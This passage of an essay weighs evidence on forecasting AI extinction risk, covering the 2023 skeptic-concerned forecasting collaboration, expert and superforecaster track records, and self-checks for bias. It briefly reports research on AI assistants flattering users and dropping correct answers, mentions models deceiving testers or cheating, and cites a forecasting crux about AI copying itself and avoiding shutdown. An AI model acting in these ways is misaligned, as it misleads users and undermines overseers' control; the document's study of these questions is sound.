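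Some skeptics raised their estimates for reasons that had little to do with AI. One doubled an estimate because most other people's were higher. Another had asked on a call how likely it was that events over the next seven years would change the participants' forecasts. This skeptic's own answer was about 50%, with any change almost certainly upward. The skeptic then realized that a forecast expected to rise is already too low, raised it tenfold, and later raised it tenfold again with "very little in the way of logic", to a final estimate of one in a million.

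A comparison group of skeptics who did no reading would have helped separate the effect of the project from the effect of the news. Without one, the best evidence available is the participants' own explanations, and people are often wrong about what changed their minds. If those explanations are right, eight weeks of argument modestly changed the views of a few people on each side, and the news changed the views of some of the others by more.

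### What they disagreed about

The skeptics took AI seriously. They put a 90% chance on AI outperforming humans at more than 95% of economically important thinking tasks by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 88%. They also saw a 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would wipe out humanity, halve its numbers or make life miserable, compared with the concerned group's 40%. Several objected to being called skeptics, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

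The two groups disagreed mostly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The skeptics expected important tasks to still need people, robots to lag behind software, and society to be slow to adopt anything new.

This reflected a difference over where the burden of proof falls. The skeptics thought that because the world usually changes slowly, many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. The concerned group pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and reasoned that people would survive only if many things went right. If disaster requires six independent things to go wrong, each with an even chance, its probability is under 2%. If survival requires six such things to go right, the probability of disaster is over 98%. Two people could therefore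 agree on the odds of each of the six things and still reach opposite extremes, depending on which assumption they started from.

The two groups also trusted different people. The skeptics said they would learn a lot from seeing superforecasters become worried. The concerned group would learn a lot if well-known safety researchers halved their estimates, but the median skeptic said this would make no difference. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating such changes of mind as signs of new evidence. That is reasonable, but someone who does this for only one side will be slow to hear about evidence that persuades the other side first.

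The skeptics seem to have understood most of the concerned group's arguments. In a survey at the end of the project, each side listed the best arguments for the other, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the skeptics' list left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right. If the disagreement started there, the skeptics may have learned the other side's conclusions better than its outlook.

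Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" at the start of their report and "strong" at the end. "Moderate" seems right, given that inconsistency and the sample of only 22 people. The version published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), changed the subtitle from exploring the method's "potential and pitfalls" to exploring its "limits".

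### What eighty hours can and cannot show

The collaboration is evidence against the idea that studying the risk is enough to make a person worried. Eleven skeptics read what the worried participants recommended, questioned their experts and talked with them for eight weeks, but did not become noticeably more worried. They should have if the arguments persuade everyone who spends time on them, whether for good reasons or bad.

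It counts equally against the idea that calm people are calm because they don't know the arguments. These people knew the arguments well enough to write most of them down, and they expected very powerful AI, but they still thought existential catastrophe this century was very unlikely. An insider can't reasonably attribute their disagreement to a lack of reading.

Both conclusions apply most clearly to people like the eleven. The skeptics had already spent months in the tournament and ended with estimates below 1%, so anyone easily persuaded by the arguments could have left the pool before the organizers chose from it. The newcomers at Harvard, who had come to hear about the danger, moved by an average of 12 percentage points in an hour. An expert in Field's survey who has never heard of instrumental convergence might be calm out of ignorance, and might also be easy to alarm with a weak argument,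 but we can't tell from the collaboration whether either is true.

One reader of the institute's summary went further, and thought that if a complicated argument doesn't persuade a group of smart people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough to overcome the usual rule that complicated arguments about the future are wrong. The reader added that people worried about AI risk had more to lose by changing their minds, since they may be among the most important people who ever lived if they are right. Someone else had already suggested that people who predict a break with history need longer arguments than people who don't, whatever their temperament. The reader thought this was probably true but didn't make the arguments more trustworthy. How much weight the superforecasters' view deserves depends on whether their skill carries over to this subject, and 80 hours of reading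 can't establish that.

The skeptics in the project got a reading list supporting concern about AI risk, but the concerned group got no matching list of skeptical work and spent less than half as many hours. We therefore know less about whether studying the best skeptical arguments at length would calm a worried person.

The largest gap in this evidence is that it covers two months rather than a career. Taken at face value, the skeptics' median rose by a fifth in 80 hours. If every further 80 hours raised it by another fifth, it would reach the concerned group's 20% after about 2,300 hours, or a little over a year of full-time work. If every 80 hours instead added another 0.02 percentage points, it would take nearly 80,000 hours, or a whole working life. We can't tell from these figures which estimate is closer, and since the skeptics' mean fell, the true effect may be zero.

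Studying a subject is also only part of being immersed in it. The skeptics kept their jobs and friends, and worked on the project in a team of skeptics. Nobody they admired thought less of them for saying 0.1%, and their salaries didn't depend on the answer. If immersion distorts judgment mainly through friendship, reputation and pay, the project left out nearly all of its distorting influence. Those same pressures could also keep an engineer calm if he has spent ten years among colleagues who think the danger is nonsense. Eight weeks of reading can't undo their influence or show how much of his calm came from it.

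A better test wouldn't have to be expensive. Fellowships that bring people into AI safety could rank their applicants, set aside the clear acceptances and rejections, and draw lots among the rest. Every year, they could ask everyone in the draw, including those who had left the field, the same question about the size of the risk. If the winners were more worried than the losers three years later, something about the work would have caused it. To find out whether the winners had learned something true, the organizers could also ask both groups to predict what AI will be able to do in a year, then compare their accuracy.

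## Do immersed people forecast better or worse?

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. Harford (2026) remarks in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this made it hard to say what the word "expert" meant. To measure how accurate expert forecasts were, Tetlock spent nearly twenty years collecting about 28,000 of them from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

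Most of his questions had three possible answers, such as a country's defense spending going up, going down or staying about the same. On average the experts did about as well as someone who gave each answer a one-in-three chance. They were hardly better on their own subjects than on subjects they followed casually. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called nearly certain didn't happen.

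Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs, who explain most events by one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many small ones. The foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts about their own specialty, perhaps because they knew enough to fit almost any fact to their big idea. Whether an expert was an optimist or a pessimist made very little difference to accuracy. A safety researcher who sees every news story as a step toward an AI takeover is thinking like a hedgehog, and so is a critic who sees every story as hype.

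### Narrower ranges, just as many misses

In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2008), Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Ilan Yaniv studied how expertise affects confidence. They asked students at the University of California, San Diego, and information technology professionals about both the university and the technology industry, so that everyone was an expert on one subject and a novice on the other. For each question, people gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. In studies like this, the ranges usually contain the true figure only about half the time.

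The experts' ranges were centered closer to the truth than the novices' ranges, but they were also narrower, so they missed about as often. Suppose a university has 28,000 students. A visitor guesses between 8,000 and 24,000, and an administrator guesses between 25,000 and 27,000. Both ranges miss, even though the middle of the administrator's range is off by 2,000 and the middle of the visitor's by 12,000. In a second experiment, both experts and novices wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices.

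If estimates of existential risk follow this pattern, an outsider should move toward the insiders' best guess but not trust how sure they are of it. Nobody can check whether these estimates follow the pattern, but it applies more directly to the dates used to make them.

Overconfidence about when dangerous AI will arrive can make people either too worried or too calm. Suppose a safety researcher is 90% sure that AI capable of overpowering humanity will arrive between 2030 and 2034, and gives another 5% to earlier dates. She thinks such an AI would have a 20% chance of killing everyone soon after it arrived, so she puts the risk by the end of 2034 at 19%. If ranges like hers contain the truth only half the time, and nearly all the extra misses are on the late side, that figure should fall to about 11%, though her estimate for the whole century would hardly change. A skeptic might accept the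 same 20% but be 90% sure that such an AI will arrive between 2080 and 2200, with 5% on either side. If he should also put only 50% on his range, with the rest split evenly between earlier and later dates, his estimate of the risk before 2080 should rise from 1% to 5%.

### An old joke about AI predictions

According to an old joke, people who predict human-level AI always expect it just before they are due to die. They would have a motive, since a superintelligent machine might cure old age. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Among 257 predictions about AI made over six decades, they found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. They then compared each date with the year when its predictor could expect to die.

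The predicted dates didn't cluster just before the forecasters' expected deaths, as they would have if the joke were true. But more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when people made them. A skeptic would say that twenty years is soon enough to attract money and late enough that nobody will hold the forecaster to the prediction.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions resembled everyone else's, which people often cited as proof that AI researchers had no special insight into the future of AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The result about lifespans doesn't depend on the error and is fairly good evidence against one crude kind of wishful thinking, though people who don't expect AI to save their lives may still want it to arrive soon for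 other reasons.

### Scoring the tournament

The 2022 tournament allows a better comparison, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

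| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. The questions were far from independent, because all four depended on how fast AI was improving in general. If they are treated as a single event, the results favor the experts by only about 2.5 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they had been independent.

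Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, experts answering within their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, as the Forecasting Research Institute also notes in a shorter summary. The typical member of the public would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

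Experts seem to have been weak at forecasting green technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by then, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

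The AI experts and the climate experts both expected more progress in their fields than the superforecasters did. AI then advanced quickly, while green technology didn't. This weakens the case that the AI experts had special insight, because if specialists simply tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, some of them will be right whenever a field does advance quickly. But the two groups of experts were mostly different people, and four AI questions and a few climate questions can't show whether specialists in general have this tendency.

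Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, also failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. A rule that always predicts no change would also put the risk of extinction at zero, and that forecast would look accurate for as long as humanity survived.

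The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Accuracy therefore didn't show whose views about extinction to trust, though the institute had hoped it would. Neither the worried participants nor the calm ones can claim to be better forecasters in general. But the accuracy scores covered every subject, so someone who had been right about AI and wrong about hydrogen would have looked average. Most participants were also about equally accurate, which makes any relationship hard to detect.

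### Who underestimated AI

Since the tournament, AI has kept improving faster than most people predicted. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed about 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen.

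| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
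| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054 | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | September 2026 |

The last row is evidence against the idea that working in a field is enough to see where it is going. The researchers had all published at leading AI conferences, and they were wrong by about 28 years. Todd wasn't much better, giving a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, was one of the few who expected this kind of progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

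Todd's record looks similar to that of the experts McKenzie and his colleagues studied. On the two tests in the table, he was more bullish than most forecasters and so closer to the actual results, but those results still fell well outside his ranges. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his range or was on course to.

He has an interest in the conclusion, because in March 2025 he published an article arguing that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and people accused him of falling for hype. But much of his review uses questions that somebody else had written in advance, and he lists his own mistakes. A bigger problem is that his review covers a period of unusually fast progress. He says nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the recent acceleration would last. Anyone inclined to expect fast progress would look good over these 18 months, just as anyone expecting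 slow progress would have during one of AI's earlier disappointments.

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total economic output and employment by now, and he thinks they were right about that too. This matters for the argument about extinction because the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration had expected slow adoption.

People who follow AI closely don't always revise their forecasts in the same direction. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Pinker mocked, is the work of some of the most immersed forecasters. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026*, three of the researchers behind it moved their dates for artificial general intelligence later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. Someone who only wanted to sound alarmed would not have moved their date later. The changes also suggest that the dates were never very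 certain, if a year of news was enough to shift them in either direction.

### The superforecasters catch up

If immersed people were seeing something real about the pace of AI, good forecasters outside the field should come to agree with them as results arrive, and that seems to have happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey asked when AI could outperform a strong professional at nearly all the work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

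The survey also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030, and the public 2037. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's importance by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, about twice as much as the experts.

We would expect this if the experts had been right and the superforecasters had noticed. It is hard to explain if forecasts of fast AI progress come only from being immersed in the AI community. Still, the superforecasters may have been learning from the experts rather than from events, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Those on the panel had also been answering questions about AI for months by then, so they were no longer complete outsiders.

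The superforecasters expected fast progress, yet they were more hopeful than the experts. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters thought AI would have a good effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of the experts and 42% of the public. The public also expected the slowest progress.

AI company employees still expect faster progress in AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. In that comparison, 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The comparison covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 members of the public (Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*).

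The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, according to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). They also reasoned similarly about its effects, since in both groups people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment. Sacher and colleagues think the difference comes from experience. Among the staff, 59% said AI cut the time a task took to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other Americans who used AI at work.

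That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out the others. Anthropic hires people who expect AI to matter, and its employees profit if it does. Their experience may also be a poor guide to other people's jobs, because AI is especially good at writing code and AI companies write a lot of it. The survey asked for beliefs about 2030, so nobody can score the answers yet. There is some reason to trust AI company staff on questions of speed, since industry leaders' forecasts have recently been more accurate than most.

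### From speed to extinction

Someone who was right that AI would improve quickly is more likely to be right about how quickly it will improve next. Concluding that AI will cause extinction requires several more premises. An AI that can do most people's jobs would also have to be able to overpower people who resisted it, and its aims would have to conflict with ours badly enough for it to do so. Developers and governments would have to fail to prevent this. The result would also have to be everyone's death, rather than a lesser disaster or a world where people survive under machine control.

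Two people can agree about speed and still disagree widely about the four further premises. Suppose both are certain that very powerful AI will exist by 2040, but one thinks each premise is 60% likely, given the ones before it, and the other thinks each is 20% likely. The first puts the risk of extinction at 13% and the second at 0.16%. We can't tell from the test scores in the tables above which of them is closer to the truth.

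Speed has some bearing on the later premises. If AI passes human ability in five years instead of fifty, people will have less time to learn how to control it, and governments will have less time to write rules. So someone surprised by how fast AI has progressed should usually raise her estimate of the risk, unless she had already allowed for fast progress. For a skeptic the increase may be small, as it was when the tournament's superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration were already 90% sure of very capable AI by 2100, so becoming certain of it would raise their risk estimate by only about a ninth if their other opinions stayed the same.

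Correctly predicting the speed of AI progress is some evidence that a person understands AI's dangers when the same theory supports both forecasts. For example, a researcher who expects more training to make models better at reaching any goal might correctly predict both higher test scores and more cheating. But many forecasts of speed need no such theory. Someone could have got most of them right by extending the trend in recent test scores, and that method gives no evidence about whether an AI would try to kill people.

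Forecasts of how AI systems will behave would be more informative than forecasts of what they can do. Worried researchers and skeptics could each predict how often the next generation of models will deceive its testers, or whether a new training method will reduce cheating or only hide it. If the worried researchers consistently did better, they would deserve more trust on whether AI systems will have aims that conflict with ours. But their record wouldn't show that they were right about how well governments will respond or whether anyone would survive.

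### What 2030 can add

The next large group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. It includes more climate questions and questions about economic measures, such as US spending on computer research and the share of people in rich countries who are working. The answers will show whether people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight, and whether the most accurate people over eight years have different views about extinction.

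Some outcomes would be much more informative than others. Experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. The few questions about catastrophes before 2030 would also do little to separate the groups if no catastrophe occurs, because nearly everyone thought one very unlikely.

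According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants in the 2023 collaboration looked for better questions, called cruxes, that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change a person's mind about the larger question. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This is closer to the disputed premises than any test score, because it concerns whether people can keep control of AI.

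Both sides said in advance how much each possible answer would change their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe. Their estimates were about 20 percentage points apart, and they expected the answer to one of their strongest cruxes to narrow the gap by about one point on average. Finding that such a system existed would presumably move the skeptics more than that, and several surprises together could move them further. But if the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, most of their disagreement will remain in 2031.

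## Checks to run on oneself, and how well they work

People can run checks now, without waiting until 2030, that give them some evidence of whether their own estimate of extinction risk is biased. Psychologists have tested a few of these checks, though on social issues, prices and personality rather than on extinction. Feeling fair is weak evidence of being fair, so the most useful checks produce a written record that another person can read. People can easily cheat at all of these checks, often without noticing.

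### Where the belief came from

A person can begin by writing down when she first held her belief, who was with her, what she had read by then, and what she would lose by giving it up. The losses should be specific, such as a job, two friendships, or the pleasure of having been right early. The exercise is meant to help her notice whether she picked up the belief from the people around her or keeps it for its rewards.

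The philosopher Joe Carlsmith recounts much of his own history with the subject in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He first heard of the danger in 2013 from a man at the Future of Humanity Institute. Carlsmith laughed and asked whether he meant like in the film *I, Robot*. Later he read Bostrom's book on superintelligence and thought the argument strong enough to take seriously, but the danger didn't feel real to him. He went to work at the institute in 2017, where he once asked someone how to picture an AI killing them and was told "whirling knives". He met the arguments through people who already believed them and accepted them years before they frightened him, but neither fact shows whether he is right.

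Apparently no experiment has shown that writing a history of how one reached one's estimate improves judgment. The people in Hansen's experiment knew that their way of judging paintings was biased and still trusted the results. Memory is unreliable, so old emails and posts are better sources. The usual way to cheat is to write a conversion story, in which a skeptic gives in only when the evidence becomes overwhelming. The history shouldn't change the estimate by itself. But if the writer finds a number that she took from someone else and never examined, she should start the other checks there.

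### Considering the opposite

Charles Lord and Mark Lepper, who had worked on the death penalty experiment, later looked for a remedy. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) describes two experiments, one on how people take in evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They got others to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by using materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. In the social issues experiment, they told participants to ask at each step whether they would have rated the same study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

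Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. This makes sense, because people who already think they are being fair can't do much with an instruction to be fair, but they can still imagine a different result.

Another version is to write down arguments for the opposite view. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, the experimenters told people that the opposite hypothesis might be true and asked them to write at least three arguments for it. This method also seems to reduce anchoring, the pull of a first number on later estimates. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less affected by a number after listing arguments against it. Someone who joined a field where everyone said 10% could list reasons why that might be far too high, and someone whose colleagues all say "basically zero" could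 list reasons why that might be too low.

Considering the opposite usually reduces bias only partly. In one experiment in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high figure rated a supplier 6.21 on cost, while those who also considered the opposite rated it 5.75. On service, the two groups' ratings were 5.30 and 5.09, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

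People can easily cheat by choosing weak arguments. A worried researcher who writes "computers can always be unplugged" has considered an opposite that an informed skeptic would not defend. She could ask a skeptic to choose the three arguments, then write the best paragraph she can for each. Hirt and Markman found that the alternative need not be the exact opposite, so she could also explain how AI might cause great harm but leave nearly everyone alive.

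### Imagining a switch

Julia Galef, who writes about reasoning, offers several short thought experiments in *The Scout Mindset* (2021). One is to imagine that a piece of evidence supported the other side and ask whether it would still seem as good. Another is to imagine that your friends no longer held a view and ask whether you would still hold it.

In 2018, Carlsmith overheard a worried person fail the test about evidence by remarking offhand that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. Few people would write this down as a policy, but many of us seem to behave this way. A skeptic does the same if he dismisses a laboratory test as artificial when the model misbehaves, then welcomes a good result from the same laboratory.

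Galef's question about evidence is nearly the same as the instruction Lord and colleagues gave in 1984, so it has some experimental support. The check works better if the result is actually hidden. A colleague can black out a new study's findings until the reader has rated its methods, so that she can't adjust her standards to fit the result.

The question about friends is harder to answer, because people have to predict how they would think in a life they haven't led. Shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study couldn't tell what had influenced them even a minute earlier. A better test is to compare what a person wrote before and after changing jobs or cities.

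A person who would give up her belief if her friends did isn't necessarily biased. If every geologist stopped believing in continental drift, the rest of us would be right to wonder what they had found. She should ask whether she would change her mind because her friends had probably learned something or because she would be lonely if she didn't.

### Stating the other side's case

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of whether people understand their opponents. Someone writes the other side's case as though she believed it. Judges who do believe it then read her version alongside real ones and try to pick out the imitation. A simpler form is to write one page, show it to someone who holds the view, and revise it until that person would endorse it.

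Trying to summarize the opposing case catches caricature and misunderstanding, but it does little about motives. Both sides of the 2023 collaboration could summarize each other's arguments well, and they still ended far apart. A good summary therefore shows only that a person understands the view she rejects. Failure is more informative, because someone who can't state a case acceptably after three tries has probably not weighed it.

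A person can pass this test by learning the vocabulary or by choosing a lenient judge. She may also treat her fair summary of the opposing view as a refutation of it, and feel that having been fair entitles her to keep her old view. The judge should look especially at the starting assumptions, which the skeptics in the collaboration partly missed.

### Keeping score

A person keeping a forecasting log writes down a few predictions about AI each month that will have answers within a year, with a probability for each and the name of someone else who will judge the outcome. At the end of the year, she groups the predictions by probability to check her calibration. She can also compute a Brier score, where lower is better. A 70% prediction scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it fails.

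The log guards against overconfidence and against remembering only the predictions that came true. The evidence for scored practice is fairly good where answers come quickly. Tetlock and his colleagues reported in 2016 that a short training in probability made people's political forecasts about 6% to 11% more accurate in the forecasting tournaments he helped run.

But good calibration doesn't always carry over to other subjects. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, note that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge questions. A researcher with an excellent record of predicting next year's test scores shouldn't assume that her extinction estimate is as reliable.

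People who score their own predictions can inflate their results by choosing easy questions or wording them vaguely. To limit this, someone who disagrees with the forecaster should choose half the questions.

Another useful check is to log one's extinction estimate on ordinary days to see how much it normally varies. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how things will go well, and on others the argument sounds suspiciously specific. Katja Grace suggested to him that people may hold only part of the evidence in mind at once. If someone's estimate varies between 5% and 20% over ten ordinary days, a move from 10% to 14% after she reads a book means very little.

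### Naming cruxes in advance

The 2023 collaboration also produced an arithmetic check. A person picks an event that might happen in the next few years and writes down how likely it is, along with what her estimate of the larger risk would be if it happened and if it didn't. The average of those two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, has to equal her current estimate.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried participant who puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. She names a crux with a 20% chance of occurring. If it occurs, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%.

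0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

They give a matching example for a skeptic at 1%, whose crux also has a 20% chance of occurring. His estimate would rise to 3.37% if it occurred and fall to 0.41% if it didn't.

0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% = 0.67% + 0.33% = 1%

If the worried woman's figures had averaged 30%, she would expect her later, better-informed estimate to average 30%, and would have no good reason to say 25% today. The calculation also prevents her from counting news in only one direction, because an event that would reassure her if it happened has to worry her a little if it doesn't.

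The method is meant to stop people from deciding what an event means only after it happens. Nobody knows yet whether it does, because most of the collaboration's cruxes won't have answers until 2030. People are also likely to pick poor cruxes. They argue constantly about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, but these turned out to be weak cruxes. The worried group's best cruxes mostly concerned AI safety research, while the skeptics' best concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways.

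A person can look open-minded by naming an event that would change his mind but will almost certainly not happen. A skeptic might promise to raise his estimate of existential risk to 50% if an AI kills a million people next year. If he thinks the chance of that is one in a million, the possibility adds almost nothing to his estimate today, and he will learn almost nothing if it doesn't happen.

### Expecting to be more worried later

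Carlsmith noticed that many people become more worried about AI whenever an impressive new model comes out, even if they had expected it to be impressive. He asks why someone who knows that the next model will frighten her isn't more frightened now.

He found the mistake in his own work. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI exists, which implies that he would then be about 92% confident of avoiding one. When he imagined facing such AI, he expected to be much more scared than that. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterward.

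The rule requires only that expected changes of opinion average zero, so people can often predict which way their opinion will move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect the newspaper to make her slightly surer. She still can't raise her estimate in advance, because there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero.

A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, which limits how likely a low estimate is to rise far. Suppose a man puts the risk at 1% and thinks he might some day put it at 10%. If the chance of that were more than one in ten, those futures alone would bring the average above 1%, however low his estimate was in the others. In general, nobody should think their estimate has more than a 50% chance of doubling, or more than a 10% chance of growing tenfold.

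Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million and later called even that too high. Someone with that estimate can expect at most a one in ten thousand chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. The limit also applies to people who are nearly sure of doom. Someone at 99.99% has to think there is at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

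A calm person can reasonably expect to become a little more worried for a while. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Grace, a man in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any such waterfall is big enough to kill him. His risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, he will pass a sign in a mile. He will most likely see no sign, and his estimate of the risk will rise to 10%. If it jumps to 50%, either he has learned something about the size of the waterfall or one of his estimates was wrong.

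We don't need an experiment to show that the averages must match, but the check assumes that a person's later judgment will be better than her present one. Carlsmith admits that it may not be. People who are afraid of flying know they will overrate the chance of a crash once they board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now to match. Carlsmith trusts his later self about AI because he will have seen more by then, and he would trust that self equally if it were calmer.

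People who expect immersion to change their estimate of the risk should adjust it now to the extent that the change will come from evidence. Suppose a woman is about to join a safety group and expects to put the risk at 20% within a year, although she now says 5%. If the group will show her evidence, she should move most of the way to 20% today. If it will mostly surround her with frightened people, her future fear will be poor evidence of danger, like fear on an airplane. She can't determine which it will be from the arithmetic, so she could write down now what she expects to learn there. An engineer who expects to grow calmer at an AI company could do the same, and either of them would be cheating if they trusted only a future self who agrees with them.

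None of this justifies keeping an old estimate just to be consistent. Carlsmith says that someone who finds last year's estimate was far too low should just say "oops".

### Outside critics, human and artificial

Other people can see mistakes that a person can't see in herself. She should give them the parts of her estimate without the final figure and ask which part is weakest. The best critic is competent and would enjoy finding an error. ALLFED's outside reviewers, for example, reached lower figures than the group had. The obvious way to cheat is to choose friends as critics. A person with a large bias blind spot may also ask for criticism and then explain it away.

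AI models will criticize an argument as many times as asked and cost almost nothing, but they tend to agree with the user. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five leading assistants and found that they praised an argument more if the user said he liked it, and often abandoned correct answers when he questioned them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered people too much. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that eleven models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who talked with a flattering model became surer that they had been in the right, and rated its answers as better.

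Newer models have since replaced those and may be better or worse, but anyone can check in ten minutes whether a model's verdict changes with the user's stated opinion. The user can paste the same argument into two separate conversations, calling it convincing in one and absurd in the other. If the verdicts differ, the user should ignore both but can still use any point they can verify, such as a multiplication error or a missing premise. The companies that train these models also have a stake in how people think about AI risk, which is another reason not to take a model's estimate as neutral.

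### Does training help?

Morewedge and colleagues tested whether a single short course could reduce bias, in two experiments with over 500 people recruited in Pittsburgh. Participants either watched a half-hour video about biases or spent about an hour playing a detective game that gave them feedback when they showed bias. The experiments covered six biases in total, including the bias blind spot.

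| Reduction in biased answers | Right after training | Two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

The effects lasted surprisingly well, and players also improved on some kinds of problem the game hadn't taught. But everyone got either the game or the video, so without an untrained group for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from taking similar tests repeatedly.

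To look for effects outside the laboratory, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge later offered the detective game to business students in Paris (*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 2019). In an ordinary class, with no mention of the game, the students had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race on a cold day, a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Anyone who compared two graphs could see that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold, but students who wanted to race could easily stop at the first graph.

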